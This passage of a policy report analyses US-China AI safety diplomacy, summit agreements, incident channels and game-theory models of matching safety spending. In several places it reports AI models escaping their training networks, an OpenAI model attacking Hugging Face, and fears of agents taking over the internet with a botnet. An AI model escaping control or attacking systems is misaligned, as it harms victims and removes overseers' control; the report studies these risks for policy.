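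If DeepSeek restores that policy to its website and someday withholds a model because of it, the dialogues may deserve some of the credit. But American developers were writing policies about similar dangers in late 2023, before the Beijing meeting, and the Chinese framework could have been copied from those.

The statements are harder to connect to anything a ministry has done. China already required companies to register public chatbots, mostly to control content, when the Ditchley Park statement called for registration. TC260, the standards committee, now warns about deception and self-improvement, and CAICT has added loss of control to its safety benchmark. Scientists may have influenced both changes, but so may the American accidents of 2026 and China's own research. Neither change requires developers to pass a test before releasing a model.

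### How close the signatories are to power

The Chinese signatories at Shanghai included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, the best-known figures in CnAISDA. They can get a hearing from senior officials, but none of them runs a ministry or a company that trains frontier models. Concordia AI's incomplete list of signatories includes only one executive of a Chinese developer, Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent don't appear in it.

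Some experts outside the dialogues have had better access to China's leaders. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials, at a study session on AI in April 2025. Xi Jinping said at the session that AI brought unprecedented risks, and he called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. Three months later, Zheng warned in a public speech that AI that controls its own training could exceed people's ability to predict or control it. What he told the Politburo about this danger is not public, so the speech shows only that someone with access to the leadership takes it seriously.

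Foreign scientists have also met Chinese officials. In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns that AI could escape human control, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. They discussed safety, according to the official account, which doesn't specify the risks.

Access to officials matters because Chinese developers seem to take their lead on safety from the state. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what three of them learned at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Graylin found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules they already consider burdensome. People close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. If these accounts are right, a scientist who persuades the CAC to require a test could achieve more than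 one who persuades several chief executives to sign a statement.

The most useful signatories may be lesser-known researchers, such as those at Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director chairs TC260's working group on AI safety.

### The International AI Safety Report

China also takes part in the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. China nominated an expert to the advisory panel, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang served as senior advisers to the first full edition in January 2025. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so a government can support it without committing to any action.

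The report still gives officials in both countries a common description of the risks, which helps when they have to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability. China again backed the report when the second edition came out in February 2026, but the United States declined to. This is weak evidence about either country's spending, but it counts against the idea that China is always the reluctant party.

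### What governments had agreed by the summer of 2026

The table grades the main events by level of evidence.

| Date | Event | Result for AI safety | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | China, the US, 26 other countries and the EU recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm | Statement |
| May 2024 | US-China talks in Geneva | An exchange of views, with no joint text | Statement |
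| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | People should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Between a statement and a commitment |
| July 2025 | China's Global AI Governance Action Plan | Proposals for shared testing and information about threats | Statement |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | A call to keep AI safe | Statement |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | An incident channel and a further round of talks | Commitment |
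| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Human control of AI, including in military decisions by the American account | Statement, or a commitment by the American account |

The Geneva talks quickly turned to other grievances. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials about American restrictions on the industry. The Biden administration never announced a second round.

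The nuclear understanding was narrower and easier to accept. It required little of either side, since neither military is known to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published no definition of human control and no way to check it.

China's 2025 plan was more detailed. Its 13 proposals include countries recognising one another's tests, a global system for sharing information about threats, safety guidelines for open-source developers, and more spending on research into how models work. But Concordia AI points out that the conference issued the plan, rather than the central government directly, and that nobody had publicly named an agency to carry it out.

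Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the same conference. Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founders reportedly include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, and no major Western democracy signed. Beijing can therefore turn a diplomatic proposal into an institution within a year when it wants to, but it has not shown the same urgency about mutually recognised safety tests.

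Xi gave the conference's opening speech the next day, the first time he had done so in its nine-year history. He presented WAICO as a milestone, praised open-source AI and promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. He also spoke about keeping AI safe and secure. According to Graylin and colleagues, one leading safety researcher joked that these remarks "could have been written by me".

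The speech makes it easier for Chinese officials and scientists to raise the subject, because nobody can accuse them of repeating a foreign concern. But the promises that included numbers were about training and access, which cost money without making any model safer, so they don't count as safety spending.

Western governments have also moved away from safety. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that the AI summits in Paris and India concentrated on innovation and investment, and that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. It finds that development has become the central theme of national AI policies in general, which would include China's.

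### Two accounts of the Washington summit

The US and Chinese governments resumed talks as part of their trade negotiations. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Xi was already in Washington for a state visit, and both governments published the results that weekend.

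*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the White House's account of the agreement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese account in a few sentences.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |
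| Dialogue | On risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November | On risks and benefits, with the next round in November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| What would count as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The accounts agree on the essentials, so neither government seems to have invented a promise by the other. The difference in names could still cause trouble. A fraud that uses a fake video of a banker is an AI-related incident, but few people would call it an incident involving superintelligence. If the two sides never agree on which incidents count, China might send a warning about deepfakes while the United States expects to hear only about models that escape or attack computer systems.

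An accident that same month shows why the definition matters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. That Sunday, one of OpenAI's models escaped from its training network, and the company took about five days to announce the resulting halt. It is unclear from the published agreement whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about this, or by when. If a model escaped at Heron AI, an invented Chinese developer, Beijing would face the same uncertainty and the embarrassment of reporting an accident to its main rival.

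The two sides also wanted different things from the November round. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

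玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out a more demanding agenda. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The article suggests they begin by agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents each side must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. The article also proposes giving more countries a say.

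Penalties for failing to report would go further than anything Bessent described. China's foreign ministry was less specific. At a briefing on 28 September, a journalist suggested that the new mechanism reflected America's preference for narrow safety talks more than China's for broad international rules. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

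### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate AI dialogue that both governments had promised for that month. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have treated the leaders' conversation as part of it. If so, they had very little time for the questions about definitions and reporting.

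The three public accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI also differ:

- Xinhua reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks, and for AI always to remain under human control. It describes this as Xi's position rather than as a joint decision.
- Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human (as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports).
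- Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of the technology.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders extended the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. That would be real progress in principle, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The understanding also doesn't cover how companies test chatbots.

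Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements also didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The channel remains a commitment, with no public evidence of a working procedure.

### Does talking lead anywhere?

Supporters of dialogue argue that governments need practice with small agreements before they can reach a large one. After the Washington summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that regular work between officials could make relations more stable than personal diplomacy alone (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). With regular contact, each side also knows whom to call. The Geneva talks produced no lasting arrangement for such contact, but the trade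 negotiations give officials a reason to keep meeting.

The order of events gives some support for this. At Venice in 2024, the scientists asked for emergency agreements between countries. In July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and several universities held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. The governments agreed on an incident channel 14 months later. Nobody has shown that these meetings led to the agreement, and the American accidents of summer 2026 probably did more to persuade politicians. But officials who suddenly wanted a channel could draw on proposals that experts from both countries had already discussed.

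Sceptics reply that Beijing gives up almost nothing in all this and wants something valuable in return. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese contacts' most frequent request in July was that Washington remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several contacts also argued that American limits on chips make AI less safe, because a laboratory with too few chips will test less thoroughly.

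That argument is partly right, since safety tests use chips. But a laboratory could just as easily use extra chips to train a stronger model. Unless it had to set some aside for testing, relaxing the controls would increase capability without guaranteeing safety.

So far, the talks don't seem to have weakened the chip controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy with a licence. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groups but said China and the United States were still in contact about the summit, according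 to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

China went ahead with the meeting and repeated its call for human control of AI. This suggests that relief from export controls is not its only reason to discuss AI safety, since it might otherwise have withheld that call. But the meeting also covered tariffs, farm exports and Taiwan, and repeating the call required little of China. China may also hope that patience will bring concessions later.

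Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong to conclude that the United States should stay away. He thinks an arrangement can be worthwhile even if Beijing gives up nothing, as long as it improves on the current situation and gives each side a new way to check on the other. He suggests a shared vocabulary for incidents and a set of tests that both countries recognise. He also proposes removing a few companies from the lists as a conditional trial.

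The first two proposals are much easier to defend because they give China no chips and would benefit Washington even if it distrusted everything else Beijing said. Removing companies is riskier because it would give Beijing something it wants before anyone knew whether safety had improved.

Graylin also expected proposals about loss of control to gain little support in China, and thought that cooperation against criminals and terrorists who use AI would be more practical. This may have been too pessimistic, because the Chinese agenda for November put serious loss of control among the first things to define. Chinese interest may have grown after OpenAI's accidents. Graylin's contacts instead doubted whether the United States would honour an agreement at all.

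The sceptics' complaint about promises that require little also applies to Washington. The Trump administration has offered talks and an alert channel, but Trump rules out strong regulation, and his administration hasn't offered to make American developers delay or test anything in exchange for the same from China. So neither government has yet had to refuse a proposal from the other that would require major concessions.

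The next opportunity is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. If the two governments name the offices that will run the channel and publish a list of incidents they must report, the first good test of the arrangement would be a warning from either government about a model developed in its own country.

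## Is matching in China's interest?

Neither government has yet had to respond to a proposal that would require it to give up much, so we can learn little from the talks about what China would accept. It may be more useful to ask what China would gain or lose by paying for safety, given what the United States does. Two small games from game theory lead to different conclusions about this, although they differ in only one number.

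### Two games

In each game, China and the United States each choose whether to spend on safety without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each result is for China, counting both its safety and its competitive position. The same numbers apply to the United States with the roles reversed.

| China | United States | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Pays | 3 | 3 |
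| Pays | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | Pays | 4 | 2 |
| Refuses | Refuses | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the United States pays, China gets 3 points by paying and 4 by refusing. If the United States refuses, China gets 0 by paying and 1 by refusing. China gets one more point by refusing in either case, so its best choice doesn't depend on how likely it thinks the United States is to pay. American officials can reason the same way. Both sides then refuse and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had paid.

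The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, but can each catch a hare alone. If the United States pays, China now does better by paying (3) than by refusing (2). If the United States refuses, China still does better by refusing. China's best choice therefore depends on q, the chance that the United States pays:

- Paying gives China 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise, which averages 3q.
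- Refusing gives it 2 with probability q and 1 otherwise, which averages 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q.

Paying is better for China when 3q is greater than 1 + q, where q is China's confidence that the United States will pay. This is true when q is above one half. At q = 0.6, paying has an average payoff of 1.8 and refusing has 1.6. The threshold is higher if paying alone has a worse payoff. If a lone payer gets −2 instead of 0, China has to be more than 75% confident that the United States will pay.

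Reassurance can be enough to get both sides to spend on AI safety in a stag hunt, but it achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where someone has to change the payoffs, for example with penalties.

### Which game fits?

The games differ only in what a side gets when it refuses to pay for safety and the other side pays. It gets 4 if the gain in position is worth more than the safety it gives up, and 2 if it isn't.

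People who expect AI to decide which country is stronger tend to describe a prisoner's dilemma. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the economic and military advantages of more powerful AI may give each country a strong incentive to break any agreement. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that it would be rational for both sides to keep pushing the technology forward unless there was very strong evidence of danger. A country that expects its own unsafe model to hurt it has less to gain by refusing to cooperate, so enough evidence of danger could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too.

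The Chinese leadership may also see less value in a short lead. Kristy Loke, a contributor to the conference report by Graylin and colleagues, thinks that Xi's emphasis on openness implicitly rejects the idea that a few months' lead is decisive. Graylin found that Chinese developers describe artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work" and as one long-term goal among several. If they mean this, they have less reason to exploit an American pause. But people who don't expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful probably don't expect overwhelming accidents either, so they also have less reason to pay for safety.

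The answer also depends on the kind of safety spending. Monitoring a company's own agents and keeping models in training off the internet mainly protect the company that pays for them. If one of DeepSeek's models broke into another company's systems, DeepSeek would have to deal with the victims and the authorities whatever American developers were doing. In the stag hunt, a side that pays alone might then get 2 instead of 0. If the other numbers stay the same, China does better by paying whether or not the United States pays, so it should pay even if it is certain that the United States won't.

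Refusals and filters are different, because they can send customers to a less strict competitor. Loke recounts that when OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face in July, a closed American model refused to help with the defence, so the defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead. For a company, this looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because strict safeguards mostly benefit third parties who would otherwise be attacked, while the developer loses the sale.

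Safety spending may look different to the Chinese government, which gains little when a customer moves from Alibaba to Moonshot but has to deal with the consequences if criminals use either company's model to attack a hospital. The decision to spend on safety can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for companies but a stag hunt for the state. The state can also change the companies' incentives by requiring all of them to spend on safety.

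Whether matching a delay is in China's interest depends mostly on the size of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A Chinese rival would gain very little by refusing to match such a small delay.

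Amodei has also suggested legally requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve their future models. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. That is roughly 30% to 80% of an American lead of six to 12 months, so China would be much more tempted to refuse to adopt the same wait.

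### The problem of second place

Both games treat the two countries alike, but China is behind. If both slow down equally, it stays behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China won't agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place.

Suppose that a joint slowdown in the stag hunt is worth only 1.5 to China instead of 3. Refusing gives China 2, so it does better by refusing even if it is sure that the United States will slow down.

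Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. If the threat cut the value of refusing from 2 to 1, paying would again be China's better choice, as long as China was more than two-thirds sure that the United States would pay too. But China would need to trust a country that had just threatened it.

### What Chinese companies have to lose

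Chinese developers are short of chips. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the best international ones, so companies still train their strongest models largely on Nvidia-class hardware that they access through partners abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis finding that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic is campaigning for tighter export controls and has a reason to choose figures that make them look effective, but Graylin, who is more critical of the controls, also thinks they impose real costs.

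Because Chinese companies have so few chips, they give up more than Western companies do when they use them for safety tests, and they may have to turn away paying customers to run monitoring. Safety teams also compete for engineers with the teams adapting models to Chinese hardware.

Price competition leaves little money for any of this. Graylin reports that Chinese customers pay for AI-generated video, but text models and general assistants earn little in China. The Shanghai conference featured more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later. A start-up trying to survive this consolidation would find it hard to delay its main product by two months.

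Developers also feel they have to keep up. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes low-level code for AI chips, described this in a blog post that went viral in September (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu expects AI to match his skill within a year, but writes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, he reasons that if he slowed DeepSeek's training, other companies' models would end his career anyway.

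Open weights are another reason not to hold models back. Alibaba's Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months, according to *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. Graylin says its valuation rests on its reputation as a national champion and on expected state support. Withholding a flagship model would risk some of that reputation.

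Withholding weights could also make recruitment harder. Amodei thinks safety practices spread between companies because job candidates ask about them, but Liu says he chose DeepSeek, and has stayed, because it makes powerful AI available to everyone. If many Chinese researchers feel the same way, competition for staff will push companies towards publishing weights.

### What they have to gain

Winning foreign customers is probably the best commercial reason for Chinese companies to match Western spending on safety. Text models earn so little in China that demand from abroad has become the industry's main source of growth. A European bank may want to see safety tests before it uses a Chinese model, and European law may require some of them. But many other customers choose Chinese models because they are cheap and have few restrictions, so it is unclear how much the average customer would reward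 caution. Companies still care about their image abroad. Graylin found that those planning to expand internationally often resist selling shares to the state, because state ownership could count against them.

Liability is a weaker incentive. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but adds that liability isn't enough on its own. It would have even less influence on a Chinese company that publishes weights. The victim of a cyberattack in Canada would have to find out which model the attackers had used, prove that its developer had been careless, and collect damages from a company that might own nothing in Canada. A company that sells an online service is easier to sue because it has contracts and records. Alibaba and Tencent, which have international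 cloud businesses, therefore have more to fear from foreign courts than a start-up does.

Companies also have reason to fear restrictions from their own government. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after officials met technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the best ones. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they felt no pressure to close their models. But if criminals used a Chinese model for a disastrous attack, the government could quickly decide to restrict access, and companies that depend on foreign revenue would lose the most. Testing models more carefully is a fairly cheap way to reduce that risk.

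Matching is cheaper still because other companies have done much of the research. Amodei says that rivals can adopt Anthropic's safety methods once it publishes them. A Chinese developer can copy test questions, monitoring designs and the format of a system card without paying for the years of work behind them. It still has to pay for the computing power to run the tests, and copying doesn't let it avoid delays. Security methods are harder to copy because companies keep many of the details secret.

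These incentives favour cheap measures such as testing, disclosure and monitoring much more than delayed training or withheld weights.

### What the government weighs

Chinese officials have strong reasons to favour growth. Graylin reports that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation, and social stability. A mayor can do well on the first three by helping an AI company expand, but gets little visible credit for persuading it to spend three months on tests.

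China's leaders also want to depend less on foreign technology. In 2018, soon after American sanctions hit the telecoms company ZTE, Xi told scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies. Every later round of chip controls has reinforced that lesson. A proposal to slow Chinese AI can sound like a request to stay dependent for longer, especially when it comes from the country that imposed the controls.

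But the government also wants control and stability. Officials who regulate what chatbots say about history are unlikely to welcome a model that nobody controls, and rapid automation could threaten stability by putting many people out of work. Loke says China's cabinet has told regulators to identify new risks and ban specific dangers promptly, without deterring companies that act in good faith. That approach is compatible with requiring tests for cyberattack or biological weapons risks, but not with a general slowdown.

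There is also an economic case for a slowdown. The Continuations post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* argues that it would give China time to build up domestic demand and rely less on exports, and would let AI companies' revenue catch up with their spending. The post proposes a joint limit on new data centres. It says that everyone is better off if all slow down together, which is true in both games, but it also assumes that someone must enforce the agreement.

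The problem for China would again be that such a limit could keep it in second place. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that, by available estimates, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. Unless China could build more than the United States, the limit would preserve most of that gap.

### Why China is the hard case for Amodei

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wanted to slow down because AI was speeding up the development of new AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal fanatically. He worried that within six to 12 months, similar agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

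But Amodei also argued that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard quotes his reasons. Amodei expects those projects to take alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. He also thinks that even if they avoid those risks, a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

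Amodei wants a delay of a year or two, but has put the usual American lead over China at no more than six to 12 months, so either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down as well. He proposes to pursue both. The United States would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, but would also refuse to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Anthropic estimated in May that tighter controls, together with measures to stop Chinese companies from training models on American models' answers, might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would roughly cover the delay Amodei wants.

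Anthropic also thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. This could be right if Chinese leaders conclude that they can't catch up and might as well negotiate. But a larger lead makes a joint slowdown less attractive to China, because the slowdown would keep China further behind.

It has also become harder to argue that Chinese developers would run risks that American ones prevent. The known escapes of 2026 happened at American companies or during tests of their models. Chinese companies publish less about their failures, so their record may not be better, but Amodei's argument works only if it is clearly worse.

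Some people who want AI to be safer think he worries too much about China. Mowshowitz says the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. On that estimate, American developers could spend months on safety and still be ahead.

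Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

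The pause makes sense if the two countries are in a stag hunt, because a large sacrifice could convince China that q is above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, the pause would give China time to catch up but no new reason to spend on safety.

### A gift to China?

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days, saying it would give China a competitive advantage. *Dario Is Right* (Grech 2026) reports that Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

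Leavy sees two ways to win the AI race: publish the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reach superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances at both. Rules that require an owner to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would discourage American companies from publishing weights, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. China already leads in open-weight models, and developing countries are adopting them quickly. Slower progress would also give China a better chance of reaching superintelligence first.

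Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their strongest models private, so delaying those models hardly affects America's position in open-weight models. If the open-weight race is the one that matters, the United States could publish more models well below dangerous levels of ability and still delay its most advanced ones.

The superintelligence argument has some force against a pause of a year or more, particularly if progress is speeding up, but very little against one of a few days. It also fails if the country that builds superintelligence first can't control it, because getting there first would then not be a victory.

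### Is the race argument proven?

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but considers Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country might lead in one of hacking, robotics, factory automation or scientific discovery without leading in the others. A better model also doesn't produce drones by itself, because someone still has to obtain the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers. Bauschard wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to say what China could then do that the United States couldn't counter, and for how long.

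He also finds a contradiction in the essay. When Amodei discusses safety, he worries that advanced AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that the same systems will obey the government that owns them. Amodei could reply that both outcomes are possible and bad, and the passage Bauschard quotes mentions both. But the more likely loss of control is, the less a lead is worth to either country, and the more their situation resembles a stag hunt.

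A very large American lead could itself be dangerous. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who proposed that everyone slow down. Anthropic's chief executive made the proposal when the company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI's risks worse, but doesn't think the industry should be left to regulate itself. This is a reason to have governments set the pace, but it doesn't show that slowing down is wrong, since a proposal can benefit Anthropic and still make people safer.

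### The replies from China

Chinese officials responded within two days. The foreign ministry called the warnings fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). The commerce ministry took them as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

The *Global Times* interviewed three experts, who made somewhat different points:

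- Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He said Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wanted to restrict its chips, computing power and models and widen the American lead.
- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.
- Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation.

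Xiang is right that the essay asks for cooperation and containment at once. The two aims are compatible, since countries often negotiate with rivals while trying to stay ahead of them, but a Chinese official would struggle to defend such a deal at home. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), makes a similar point about Amodei's language. The writer thinks it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being called a grave danger.

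The *Global Times* chooses its experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general. Liu Shengyu's blog post is better evidence, because he wrote it on his own account and worried about the censors. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI, and he compared Anthropic's control of it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but found that online comments from China's technology community overwhelmingly supported the post. Commenters on a viral post are not a representative sample, but they include the kind of engineers whose cooperation any safety measure would need.

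Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing look for commercial motives or a coordinated plot against China, and often miss how sincerely American AI leaders hold their beliefs. If so, Chinese officials may dismiss real offers along with false ones. In a stag hunt, this distrust is enough to stop both sides from paying, even if both would rather pay.

But the Chinese critics mostly attacked Amodei's motives and the chip restrictions, and said much less against testing. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accuses American companies of trying to keep their market dominance, but also says that legitimate safety concerns require global discussion. An official could reject the slowdown and still support tests for dangerous abilities. Chinese developers have published more safety work since September.

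### Matching late

China's rejection may also reflect how capable its models are so far. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) interpret the rejection as a response to geopolitics rather than a permanent position. Singer thinks it may well change once Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

A developer that is behind will reach each dangerous capability later, so it may also spend on precautions later. OpenAI had concluded by 1 September 2026 that Astra's hacking ability was Critical. If Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind, they will reach that level between March and September 2027. Until then, if a Chinese company hasn't taken OpenAI's precautions, it may be refusing to match Western spending, or it may not need them yet.

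Late matching would reduce an American lead only a little. Suppose an American developer is nine months ahead and delays for two months when its model becomes dangerous. Its lead falls to seven months. When the Chinese developer reaches the same level and also delays for two months, the lead returns to nine. If published methods let the Chinese company finish its safety work in one month, the lead returns only to eight. But if the Chinese company never delays, the American one falls behind by the end of its fifth two-month pause.

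The American developer has to decide about its first pause before it knows which of these will happen. It can learn something from smaller precautions, such as Moonshot's decision to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Better evidence will come when a Chinese model is as good at hacking as Astra was. If the Chinese developer publishes the weights straight away, being behind will no longer explain the difference in caution.

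## Would a mutual promise be kept, and could it be checked?

If an American developer delays a model now, it has to guess what a Chinese developer will do later. A promise between the two governments would help only if each side thought the other likely to keep it. In the simplest stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the better choice only if the other player cooperates too, each side's confidence would have to be above one half. China has a mixed record on two earlier promises that outsiders could partly check: an agreement with the United States not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and the worldwide ban on producing CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone.

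### The hacking agreement of 2015

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack computers to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly help anyone else do so. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying and provided for no inspectors.

The best public figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye followed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state, and counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them into American networks. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers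 said China seemed to be keeping its promise. American intelligence officials quietly agreed that break-ins had declined, according to MIT Technology Review.

But the agreement probably caused only a small part of the fall, which had begun more than a year earlier, in mid-2014. Lawfare reads FireEye's chart as showing a drop from 60 or 70 a month to below 10 by the autumn of 2015. FireEye attributes the fall to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. The United States had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and shortly before Xi's visit newspapers reported that it was preparing sanctions.

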